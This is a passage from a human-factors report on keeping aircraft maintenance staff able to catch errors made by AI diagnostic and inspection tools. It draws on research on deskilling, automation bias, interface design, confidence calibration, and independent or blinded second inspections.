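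Cockpit findings about how fast people regain manual control probably don't apply to maintenance planners, who don't steer anything from second to second. The loss of understanding that occurs when a machine receives and interprets the information is more likely to apply, because a planner can be cut off from the evidence in much the same way as a pilot. The cockpit experiments did not involve maintenance staff, so it is unknown whether the loss would be as large.

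People may not notice that they have lost track. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation overestimated their situation awareness and their readiness to respond. They were also slower to recognise hazards than people driving manually. If planners are similar, asking them whether they feel they understand an aircraft's condition will not reveal much. It would be better to ask what is causing the fault and when they expect it to return, then compare their answers with what happens.

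Programmers, like maintenance workers, often have time to investigate problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite accounts of programmers who become so mentally distant from code written by AI agents that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems. Some of this evidence is self-reported, so it can't establish how common the difficulty is, but it suggests that having time to investigate is not always enough for someone who played no part in the work.

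Gaube and colleagues list handover as one way human oversight can reduce harm. The person takes over when an AI system fails or reaches its limits, and needs enough situation awareness to do so safely. For a mechanic, handover often comes when the software has run out of suggestions and the warning is still on. The mechanic may be able to recover the facts from the records, but needs diagnostic skill to make sense of them.

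### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about people who supervise automated industrial processes. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must also step in when the automation fails. Both jobs require more skill than routine operation, but automation has taken away the routine operation through which people gained and kept that skill.

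Suppose a maintenance base deals with 100 hydraulic faults a year, 90 straightforward and 10 difficult. Mechanics used to diagnose all of them. Software now diagnoses the 90 correctly, and the mechanics get only the difficult ones. They have lost nine-tenths of their practice, including the ordinary cases that taught them what a worn pump or a failing sensor usually looks like. They may also go weeks without diagnosing anything before each difficult case.

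One weakness in Bainbridge's argument is that mechanics with fewer faults to diagnose have more time for each of the 10, and regular work on difficult cases might make them better at those. A hospital specialist usually becomes more skilled by seeing mainly patients whom other doctors couldn't diagnose, but has already seen many ordinary patients during training. Whether the argument applies to a particular mechanic therefore depends partly on what they learned before the software arrived.

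She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, so the plant benefited from skills that their successors would not have. An airline could likewise introduce diagnostic software, see no loss of skill for ten years, and then lose that skill when the older mechanics retire.

### What mechanics say about digital aircraft

The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) has studied this question in maintenance itself. For NLR's *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), Nabben held workshops with 43 maintenance instructors and interviewed 12 licensed mechanics. Six worked for the Dutch armed forces and had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the NH90, and six worked for the airline KLM and had moved from the Boeing 737 to the 787.

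The mechanics described a change much like the one in the hydraulic example. Older aircraft gave them parameters, while newer ones often gave results or recommendations. They couldn't always see how a proposed repair related to the original problem, or which data the system had used. Many faults that a mechanic would once have fixed by replacing a part now required a computer test and a reset in the cockpit. Because mechanics could swap whole units, detailed knowledge of what was inside each one had become less important.

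The mechanics generally trusted the systems and felt well supported by them. Once they were used to the new aircraft, they found the mental work equally complex or simpler, but the procedures left less room for interpretation. One test could fail because the instructions told the mechanic to turn on the hydraulics when they were already on. The mechanic then had to work out whether the order of the steps had a safety purpose or just reflected how someone had programmed the computer.

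NLR reports that, in their experience, they "should never think they know better than the system". Yet when the fault isolation manual had no answer, they didn't immediately call the engineering department, since that could delay the aircraft. They combined the information they had, reset systems and discussed the fault with colleagues, and some shared photographs in a group chat. So they still did troubleshooting, mostly in cases that the software and the manual didn't cover, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

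The mechanics were not worried about losing their own knowledge and skills. They said their generation still wanted to understand how things worked, but they were less sure about future mechanics, who might follow the automation without questioning it. They also didn't know whether mechanics would still need to think for themselves, because that would depend on how accurate the automation became.

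The instructors were more pessimistic. They listed loss of troubleshooting skills, lack of hands-on experience and ignorance of how the computer reaches its results. Some thought mechanics were getting lazy. The instructors' concerns deserve attention because they see trainees every year. But Nabben opened each workshop with a five-minute presentation on the possible risks of automation, and the instructors then listed risks much like those in the research literature, so some instructors may have been repeating what they had just heard. People who teach troubleshooting also have a professional reason to think that mechanics need more training in it.

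Nabben did not measure anyone's skill and found no validated data on incidents caused by automation in maintenance. The systems in question followed programmed rules and did not learn from data. They mainly went wrong when events combined in a way that nobody had programmed for. A machine learning model might handle some of these combinations better, but a mechanic could find it harder to work out why the model had made a recommendation.

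### What troubleshooting depends on

Little research exists on how mechanics decide what is wrong with an aircraft. Mrusek and Douglas point out that researchers have studied decision-making much more in the cockpit than in maintenance. They also point out that troubleshooting is not a simple sequence of steps. A mechanic may form a theory, run a test, reject the theory and go back to the records, all under pressure to get the aircraft ready.

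Mrusek and Douglas draw on naturalistic decision-making, a group of theories about how experienced people make decisions under real working conditions. In one of these theories, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues describe experts as recognising patterns from earlier cases. A mechanic who has dealt with several bad connections may think of the plug as soon as they hear that the pressure dropped instantly to zero. If mechanics diagnose faults this way, they need a large stock of remembered cases, and approving software's correct diagnosis may add less to that stock than working out the diagnosis themselves.

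Error statistics are unlikely to show whether diagnosis is getting worse. In a 1994 study that Mrusek and Douglas cite, 56 per cent of maintenance errors were omissions, 30 per cent were incorrect installations and 8 per cent involved the wrong part. These categories mostly describe how people carried out the work. A mechanic who correctly installs a sensor the aircraft didn't need has followed the procedure, so the wrong diagnosis may appear in the records only as a fault that came back.

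Research on other skills gives mixed evidence on how fast troubleshooting might fade. NLR's literature review cites studies in which people forgot fixed procedures sooner than skills that required active thought, which suggests troubleshooting would be fairly durable. But it also cites an analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998), in which complex mental skills faded more than complex physical ones. If troubleshooting follows that pattern, a mechanic who has relied on diagnostic software for several years might still replace a pump quickly but be slower to work out whether it needs replacing.

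Losing diagnostic skill would affect oversight as well as repairs. In another study cited by NLR, people who were better at a task without automation also found it easier to identify and correct the automation's errors. If the same is true in maintenance, an airline that lets diagnostic skill decline can't rely on its mechanics to notice when the software is wrong.

### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

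The best-known recent study of skill loss with modern AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

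The researchers compared those unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and in 22.4 per cent of the unaided ones afterwards (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

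It is much less certain that the software caused the fall. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the patients could have affected the result. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may find fewer growths.

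If AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill in the usual sense. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when there was none. This habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, but the study didn't follow the doctors long enough to show whether it did.

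The closest equivalent in aircraft maintenance is an inspector who normally uses an image tool but sometimes must work without it, perhaps because it isn't approved for some structures. The study gives an airline a reason to compare that inspector's unaided results from before and after the tool was introduced. It is much less relevant to fault diagnosis, in which a mechanic reasons from readings and records over hours or days.

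### Losing a skill and never learning it

An experienced mechanic who no longer traces faults may become slower and less confident, but usually still knows how the system works and what a good diagnosis looks like. Some practice may bring much of the skill back. A new mechanic who has only worked with diagnostic software has no earlier skill to recover, and may not realise this because they have always been able to close their jobs.

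NLR's review repeats an example of this loss of skill that the industrial engineer Colin Drury took from shops. Once cash registers did the sums, employers no longer needed cashiers who could calculate, so they could choose from more applicants. When a register broke down, the cashiers might not be able to do the sums themselves, because some would have got out of practice and others would have been hired without the skill.

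The evidence that experts lose skill is thin, and there is even less evidence that novices in maintenance fail to acquire it. The doctors in the Polish study were all experienced, as were the mechanics in Nabben's interviews, who could only guess about their successors. An airline can test experienced mechanics before and after it introduces diagnostic software, but new mechanics have no earlier performance to compare against. The airline would have to compare trainees who learned with the software to trainees who learned without it, on faults that both groups had to diagnose unaided.

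Ordinary performance figures could hide a difference in diagnostic skill. Suppose that, at the maintenance base with 100 hydraulic faults, a mechanic trained on older aircraft solves 8 of the 10 faults that the software can't, while one who learned only with the software solves 3. With the software's help, the first mechanic would resolve 98 per cent of all faults and the second 93 per cent. Both rates look good, but the second mechanic would leave seven faults unsolved each year instead of two.

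## How the AI should present its advice

A mechanic who reads "Replace pressure sensor" on a screen gets little practice at diagnosis. The same software could display the readings from both hydraulic sensors and the dates of the last two replacements, and leave the mechanic to work out that a plug was losing contact. Designers can often switch between these two kinds of screen without changing the model behind them. The choice also affects how easily mechanics accept a wrong answer.

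### Which stage to automate

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions to automate, and how far. It starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The model has four stages, and a designer can automate each one a little or a lot. The meta-analysis of 18 automation experiments later used the same stages. The table applies the model to the rudder panel.

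| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The inspector aims the camera and the software stores the image | A drone photographs every panel and software discards images it classes as unimportant |
| Analysing it | Software sharpens the temperature differences | Software labels each patch as water, an old repair or harmless |
| Choosing an action | Software lists possible next steps | Software picks one, which stands unless the inspector vetoes it |
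| Carrying it out | Software fills in a work order for the inspector to send | Software orders the repair and updates the records |

The settings are largely independent, so an airline could automate the analysis heavily and leave the choice of action entirely to people. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a EUROCONTROL paper, describes a prototype assistant for remote air traffic control towers that uses the veto arrangement, taking certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

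One reason for the software to leave the choice of action to a person is that choosing makes the person relate the facts to each other. People also tend to remember what they worked out themselves better than what they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. The meta-analysis pointed the same way, but only two of its experiments addressed this point.

Inspection tools do not clearly separate analysing from choosing. The label "no defect" is analysis, but it works as a recommendation if the inspector only has to agree with it for the panel to go back into service. A designer who wants the tool to stop at analysis would have to leave out the overall label and show only the patches.

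Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models hold in complex systems. They agree with Kaber that research should move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

### Recommendations and continuous support in the cockpit

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compares a tool that recommends with one that stops short of recommending. In the experiment, 32 professional pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with a tablet that listed nearby airports. They had to decide where to land after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination.

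Eight pilots used each version of the tool. The basic version showed a table of runway, weather and fuel data. The recommendation version ranked the airports once an emergency began and labeled up to three of them as the best. The continuous version ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow or red, but never recommended an airport. The combined version highlighted possible problems during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency.

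In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but didn't account for the other aircraft that would be heading there. When this happened in real life, Hanover filled up. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had raised the traffic problem without prompting, so it was fair to expect pilots to think of it.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
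|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the basic table and recommendations alone was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain with groups of eight, and the estimated sixfold increase has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 39. The evidence that continuous support makes recommendations safer is even weaker, because a gap of 6 against 3 or larger would arise by chance about one time in six. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both were among the three who had ignored the recommendations and reasoned for themselves.

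The bias remained when the tool gave no recommendation. The tool highlighted slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots with the basic table said little or nothing about the wetness, but many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they thought the runway was fine.

Recommendations alone also saved the least time after the engine failure. Pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the basic table, and the smallest gain came from recommendations alone. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues explain that pilots who had followed the airports during the flight already had a plan, which the recommendation confirmed, while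 the others had to check the recommendation first.

In maintenance, continuous support might mean that an engineer sees the pressure trends of that night's aircraft at the start of the shift, before any warning. An interruption may undo the benefit. Pilots who had spent several minutes dealing with the engine failure had to re-orient themselves, partly because the aircraft had kept moving. A parked aircraft stays where it is, but an interrupted engineer may have worked on two others before returning to it.

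### Evidence and history instead of a verdict

Software can direct attention without giving an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues (2021) that takes pathologists to regions of an image that might contain a tumour, without revealing how the model classified them. The designers set the threshold to catch as many tumours as possible, even though this produced more false marks. A pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested regions can then be fairly confident that the rest of the image contains no tumour.

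For the hydraulic fault, the equivalent would be a timeline of both sensors' readings, the flight times and every part that mechanics had replaced. This helps with commission errors, because the contrary evidence is already on the screen when the mechanic decides. The software could also suggest a test to distinguish between the possible causes, such as checking the plug's contact when cold. A proposed redesign of a sepsis tool similarly suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the doctors' uncertainty.

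Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit of this kind of help was a quick overview of a lot of information. All 32 accepted the highlights, whereas 11 rejected the recommendations or found them unhelpful. But six complained that the full table overwhelmed them, and somebody still has to decide what goes into it. A timeline that left out the earlier sensor replacements would mislead a mechanic as much as a wrong verdict would.

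A threshold set to catch nearly every wet panel also produces many false marks. The imaginary panel tool finds 95 per cent of wet panels and wrongly marks about 100 dry ones in 5,000. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, raising detection to 99 per cent would increase the false marks to about 420. Finding roughly one more wet panel would mean checking more than 300 extra dry ones.

### Recording the inspector's judgement first

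Delaying the tool's output is another way to keep it from steering the inspector. The inspector studies the unmarked image and records a finding, which the software locks before showing the tool's marks. The two checks therefore stay independent.

Some pilots suggested the same order and compared it to good practice between crew members. One captain said he avoids naming his preferred airport first because the first officer might simply agree. If the first officer speaks first, the captain may learn that he has made a mistake.

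According to Zhang and colleagues, trials by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that people engaged more when they had to decide before seeing the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people engaged more when the recommendation appeared after a delay. But these designs made the tools less pleasant to use and gave people no help with their first judgement. Most research of this kind used simple tasks and participants without relevant expertise, so it is uncertain how much a licensed inspector would benefit.

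The order of work doesn't determine what happens when the inspector's finding and the tool's disagree. An inspector who recorded "possible water" might withdraw it after seeing a clean result from the tool. A stricter rule would require a second scan whenever either the inspector or the tool flags a panel. If each wrongly flags 2 per cent of dry panels, independently, this rule would send about 197 dry panels in 5,000 for another scan, roughly twice as many as the tool would alone.

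The main drawback of having the inspector read every image before seeing the AI's advice is the time it takes. It would require the 400 or so hours estimated earlier and remove the saving that probably justified buying the tool. This approach therefore suits structures where a missed defect could bring down the aircraft, and perhaps a random sample of the others.

### Explanations

An image tool might explain its output by colouring the pixels that most influenced a classification. Gaube and colleagues suggest that explainability may be necessary for effective oversight, and one would expect people who can see the reasoning to catch the errors in it.

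Trials give only mixed support for explaining the AI's advice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) as evidence that explanations can lead people to follow the AI even when it is wrong. They also cite Eiband and colleagues (2019), who studied "placebic" explanations, which contain no real information. Bussone and colleagues (2015) and Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that experts in healthcare also over-relied on AI. Interactive explanations did not reduce over-reliance in a trial by Liu and colleagues (2021).

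For example, if the tool mistakes a wet patch for an old repair, the coloured pixels will probably be on the patch, as they would be if the label were right. The inspector sees the colour in the right place and may take this as support for the label, although it doesn't help to tell water from filler.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found conditions in which explanations reduced over-reliance, though Fok and Weld (2023) question how often real applications meet them. A sensible test for a maintenance tool is whether the explanation makes its answer easier to check. "Classified as repair because of edge shape" gives an inspector little to check. If the tool instead cites "Repair record 14 March 2023, same position", the inspector can look for that record and has reason to doubt the label if it doesn't exist.

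The pilots' questions suggest designers may be explaining the wrong thing. Three pilots asked why the tool had made a particular recommendation, but 17 asked what it had taken into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. An inspector might similarly want to know whether a patch's stated width includes the blurred edge.

### Confidence figures and graded alerts

Confidence figures have a better record. Zhang and colleagues report that several trials, including one by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), found that showing the model's confidence helped people rely on the model more appropriately. If a "no defect" result comes with a figure of 60 per cent, the user knows to look harder, which they wouldn't know from the result alone. The benefit depends on *calibration*, meaning that results labelled 97 per cent are right 97 per cent of the time. Good calibration is hard to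 achieve, and models can be wrong with high confidence.

Even a calibrated figure can mislead when defects are rare. Suppose a tool gives a 97 per cent chance that a rudder panel is dry, and only 0.4 per cent of panels contain water. This panel has a 3 per cent chance of containing water, which is seven and a half times the average. It deserves more attention than an average panel, but "No defect, 97%" looks reassuring.

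The figure may also come from a test set with far more wet panels than the hangar has. If $r$ is the chance of water according to the test set, $p_0$ the share of wet panels in that set and $p$ the share in the hangar, the chance $q$ for a panel in the hangar follows from

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

If $r$ is 0.03, half the test panels are wet and 0.4 per cent of panels in the hangar are wet, then $q$ is about 1 in 8,000. The formula assumes that wet panels produce the same kinds of image in the hangar as in the test, and that dry panels do too.

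| What "97%" could mean | Chance that this panel is wet |
|---|---|
| Calibrated on panels from this fleet | 3 in 100 |
| Calibrated on a test set in which half the panels were wet | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Share of all test images that the tool classified correctly | Unknown |
| Raw score that nobody has calibrated | Unknown |

An inspector can't tell from the screen which of these applies. An airline would also struggle to confirm the best of them, because it would have to open or rescan about 24,000 panels of this kind, and find them all dry, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 8,000 are wet.

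A graded alert replaces the number with a few categories. In the earlier example of 10,000 health monitoring checks, one threshold produced 9 true and about 200 false alerts, and a very high one produced 6 true and 10 false. An airline could use both, with red above the high threshold and amber between the two. More than a third of red alerts would be real, so engineers would have good reason to act on them at once. The amber alerts would include the other 3 real faults and about 190 false alerts, so only about 1.6 per cent would be real.

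Grading the alerts by colour puts the urgent work first, but one in three detected faults is now marked amber, and engineers will learn that amber alerts are nearly always wrong. Grading makes sense only if an amber alert triggers a quick check that people actually do. The colours also need to match the danger, as the wet runway at Berlin showed.

### Cases outside the training data

An out-of-range warning is meant to catch cases unlike those the tool learned from, such as a new kind of composite repair, where its confidence figure may not drop even though its results get worse. The simplest version checks the job's part number, material, camera and known repairs against a list. If any of them isn't on the list, the software withholds its result and the inspector works without it. A statistical version measures how far the new image is from the training images and gives a warning when the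 distance exceeds a set limit.

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 panels have the new repair. A statistical check that recognises 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 4,900 would return 227 panels to ordinary inspection. The tool, which was not trained on such repairs, would still give the other 20 repaired panels a normal-looking result. Checking the part and repair records should come first, because it would catch all 100 if the records were complete. The statistical check might then catch repairs missing from the records.

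General disclaimers seem a poor substitute for warnings about the case at hand. Zhang and colleagues told their pilots that the AI did not consider anything missing from the table. Traffic was missing, and six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still overlooked it. A specific warning, such as "This panel has a repair type that the tool was not trained on", is more likely to change what somebody does, though the study didn't test one.

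### Asking for a reason

A prompt can require the inspector to give a reason before accepting the tool's result. This is meant to discourage inspectors from accepting results out of habit. It resembles the designs that made people think before seeing a recommendation, except that the inspector has already seen the result and may look for a reason to fit it.

In the cockpit study, pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations. Some relaxed them until the tool recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the result as confirmation. One pilot couldn't get the tool to recommend his preferred airport and thought further about his decision, which was a more useful outcome.

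The software should request a detail that the inspector can supply only by looking, such as the width of the largest patch or the number of the repair record that explains it. Inspectors would soon fill a free-text box with "checked, OK". The software should also require reasons for accepting a result as well as for rejecting it, because a tired inspector has an incentive to agree if only rejection requires typing.

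Answering prompts on all 4,881 unmarked panels in the earlier example would take about 41 hours at 30 seconds each. It would be more sensible to prompt only on panels with a visible patch or panels where the inspector's first finding differed from the tool's.

### What overseers asked for

Researchers created most of these designs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) instead asked people who had just overseen an AI to design their own screens. The twelve participants, computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience, checked an AI's marking of student tests, then worked on their designs on paper in groups of three.

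Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything, which was impossible in the time and left many frustrated. One said the layout of the answers had brought back the old habit of grading exams. They felt they did better when they concentrated on extreme or borderline cases, such as a student who was about to fail.

Faas and colleagues found that overseers have four needs: a clear role, insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people and with the AI. They combined these with an established model of good work to produce twelve points for designers to consider. One example is a screen with a "change grading" button but no "accept" button, so that overseers don't feel they have to approve every answer. Another example is showing the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, which may reveal its weak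 areas better than showing its certainty on every test.

The lack of an approval button suits outcome monitoring, where a planner who oversees staff assignments could correct the odd one and leave the rest. For rudder panel inspections, it would be dangerous, because the software would treat an image nobody had opened the same as one an inspector had passed. The participants also liked to start with the cases where the AI was least certain. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it leaves the AI's confident mistakes until last.

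Some workshop groups wanted to make the work less solitary. One added a page for sharing strange answers with fellow graders, and another added a penguin that danced when a student did well. A shared page of odd cases could be valuable in a hangar, where mechanics already exchange photographs. A human-like assistant is less attractive, and Faas and colleagues warn that it may increase bias. The workshops produced designs on paper and didn't measure whether they helped anyone catch more errors.

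The same limit applies to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, which contains 165 requirements in eight areas. Project teams applied them to two cockpit prototypes and one control tower prototype, and found the approach acceptable. This is useful to know before adopting such a long list, but the finding concerns designers, and none of the prototypes was for maintenance.

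### Links to the approved manual

A language model can write a convincing torque value that appears in no manual. To reduce this risk, developers have the software search the approved manuals first and give the model the best-matching passages to answer from. The screen can then link each statement to the exact passage. For limits and torque values, displaying the passage word for word is safer, because a paraphrase can lose a condition such as "with lubricated threads".

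A genuine passage from the manual can apply to a different aircraft from the one being worked on. Manuals for one aircraft type contain different instructions for different serial numbers and modifications, so the software should filter the instructions by the aircraft's registration, modifications and fitted parts. It should also check that the passage comes from the current revision and look for temporary revisions that change it. The screen should show these details beside the answer so the mechanic can compare them with the aircraft.

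Suppose the bolts on the original hydraulic pump need 25 newton metres of torque and those on a modified pump need 31. A mechanic fitted the modified pump last month, but nobody updated the record. The software filters by the record, finds the current page and displays 25 with a working link, so every check passes even though the value is wrong. Asking the mechanic using the software to enter the part number from the pump's data plate would catch this error, though they would have to walk to the aircraft to read it.

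When the search finds no good match, the software should refuse to answer. A strict cut-off for matches will cause refusals when the mechanic's wording differs from the manual's, and mechanics who get too many refusals may go back to memory or ask a colleague. A loose cut-off lets the model answer from a passage about something similar. A mechanic could also read the refusal "No limit found" as "No limit applies", so a message such as "The search found no approved passage; use the manual index" is harder to misread.

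Links don't prevent several other errors. The model can misstate the passage it cites, or cite one page and miss a warning on another. The manual itself may contain a mistake. If a mechanic has misdiagnosed the hydraulic fault, the model will give correctly sourced instructions for replacing a sensor that works. Links also don't help mechanics who don't open them. The trials on explanations give some reason to worry that mechanics will accept an answer more readily just because it cites a source, which is another argument for showing the passage itself on the screen.

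### Redesigning "No defect, 97%"

Suppose an inspector is examining a composite rudder panel by thermography. The image shows a faint patch 20 mm across. The patch is water, but the tool has classified it as an old repair, and the screen shows "No defect, 97%" above an "Accept" button. An inspector in a hurry could press the button without noticing the patch.

A redesigned screen could take the inspector through the following steps:

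1. The image appears without marks or a verdict. The inspector outlines anything suspicious, or records that there is nothing, and the software locks the entry.
2. The tool's outlines appear, including faint patches that it considers harmless. Beside them are the previous image of the same area, the panel's repair history and the allowable damage size.
3. A line states what the tool has and hasn't taken into account: "Image only. Repair records not used. Panel type and camera within training range."
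4. A count of confirmed results replaces the percentage: "Of 400 patches with similar scores in this fleet, 12 were water."
5. The inspector chooses between no defect, allowable damage, and further inspection or repair. No option is preselected, and there is no button for accepting the AI's answer.
6. If the inspector chooses "no defect" while a patch remains outlined, the screen asks what explains it and requires a repair record number or a second measurement.

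The count in step 4 is an invented example, chosen to match the 3 per cent chance of water implied by a calibrated confidence of 97 per cent. An airline without enough confirmed results for a real count should leave that line out.

| Change | Evidence for it | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's finding first | Over-reliance fell in trials that Zhang and colleagues review | Mostly simple tasks with non-experts | Minutes per image |
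| Patches and history in place of a verdict | More pilots overlooked traffic with recommendations than with the basic table | Cockpit simulator, eight pilots per group | More to read |
| Statement of what the tool covers | 17 of 32 pilots asked what it took into account | Interviews and comments in the same study | Someone has to keep it accurate |
| Count in place of "97%" | Confidence figures improved reliance in several trials; the count itself rests on the arithmetic above | Experiments outside maintenance | Years of confirmed results |
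| No "Accept" button | Overseers wanted a screen that fitted their role | Workshops by Faas and colleagues, on paper | One more decision |
| Reason for a remaining patch | Indirect, from trials that made people think before seeing advice | Experiments outside maintenance | Typing, and stock answers |

The new screen gives the inspector two chances to notice the patch, first in the plain image and again when the tool outlines it. The repair history is empty, so the inspector has no record number to enter. The inspector can no longer easily answer "old repair" and will probably order a second scan.

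The redesign would not help if the patch were too faint for either the inspector or the tool to detect, or if nobody opened the panel's image because the software had filed it as clean. It could do harm if the extra outlines led inspectors to send hundreds of sound panels for rescanning and, after a few months, to ignore the outlines. An airline should therefore have qualified inspectors try both screens on the same images, and should count the wet panels they pass, the dry ones they send back and the minutes they take.

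## How to organise checks, shifts and training

A redesigned screen does little to help an inspector who has 15 seconds for each image, or whose manager objects to every repeat scan. The airline decides how much time people have, who checks their work and what they practise. It can also find out how many of the software's mistakes they catch, although the easiest figures to collect are poor measures of this.

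### The second inspector

Aviation already uses independent inspections to catch one person's mistake in safety-critical work. Under the UK CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, an authorised person does or supervises the task and takes full responsibility for it. An independent qualified person then inspects the work and attests that it is satisfactory before the authorised person signs off the task or releases the aircraft. The independent person needs training and experience in that particular inspection, but doesn't need certifying privileges.

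After work on flight controls, for example, a second person examines every part that the mechanic disconnected or disturbed, and confirms that the controls move fully and in the correct direction. Mechanics may reinspect their own work only when unforeseen circumstances leave no one else available. A shortage is not unforeseen if the airline never assigned a second inspector to the night shift.

"Independent" here means a different person, who may well know the first inspector's conclusion, as the guidance doesn't require the organisation to hide it. This hardly matters for a control cable, because the second inspector can pull on it. But with a faint patch in a thermography image, hearing that the tool and a colleague both classified it as an old repair may be enough to persuade the second inspector.

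There is little evidence that second checks work. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies outside healthcare, two of them in aviation. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine. The other studies covered chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search, so they can't rule out a benefit in aircraft maintenance, but an airline shouldn't assume one.

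Shared checks may miss failures partly because each person makes less effort when someone else is also checking. In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of cross-checking an automated system found 25 per cent fewer of its failures than people who worked alone. Even a team's combined results were no better than one person's. When team members expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and their combined results were then better than one person's. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar pattern, although expecting feedback there reduced the loss in performance without eliminating it.

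A reliable first checker can also make the second one less careful. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. Those who checked second learned that their partner made almost no errors. They checked less often as time went on, and missed more defects than people who checked alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) studied people who checked images after a robot had, which is a fairly close match for an inspector working after an AI tool. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received images on which the robot had already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but it then missed 5 defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these 5 on average, and students working alone found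 4.2.

The first group therefore missed about a third of the defects the robot had missed, compared with a sixth for people working alone. This gap is smaller than the one between the 60 and 20 per cent assumed earlier for the rudder panels. But about a quarter of the images contained a defect, so the students had more reason to stay alert than an aircraft inspector would.

Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and took their time. The students working with the robot seem to have looked in the right places but paid less attention. An airline could not detect such inattention by logging how long each image stayed open and which parts the inspector viewed.

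### Hiding the AI's output

A blinded check keeps the second inspector from seeing either earlier result. For the rudder panels, it could work like this:

1. The first inspector examines the panel with the AI tool and records a finding.
2. The second inspector receives the plain image, the panel's repair history and the damage limits.
3. The software locks the second finding before it reveals the other two.
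4. If the findings differ, a third inspector decides or the panel gets another scan.

If the airline sends the second inspector only the images that the tool passed as clean, the inspector will soon work out what the tool concluded. The queue should therefore also include some images that the tool marked, with the marks removed.

Blinding has some support from other fields. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Responses were more accurate with independent checking than with collaborative checking.

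The largest body of data comes from English breast screening, where the computer can show the second reader "Entered" instead of the first reader's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records for 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't.

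When the first reader had found nothing, however, the second recalled about 2.3 per cent of women with or without blinding. This comparison is more relevant to an airline worried about panels that the tool has wrongly passed. There was also no clear change in the number of cancers found. The screening centres had not adopted blinding at random, so other differences between them may have influenced the results. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinded reading detected 83 per cent of cancers and unblinded reading 76 per cent, but blinded reading led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

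In all these screening studies, the first reader was a person. In the circuit-board experiment, it was a machine, and people who saw none of its marks found more of what it missed. A blinded check after an AI tool probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The extra work is easier to estimate. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms, and blinded second readers found another 82. Each additional cancer found required about 1,200 extra readings and seven or eight extra recalls.

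For the panels, let $t$ be the reading time, $p$ the base rate, $m$ the share of wet panels that the software misses and $d$ the share of those that a blinded inspector finds. Then

$$\text{hours per extra wet panel found} = \frac{t}{p \times m \times d}$$

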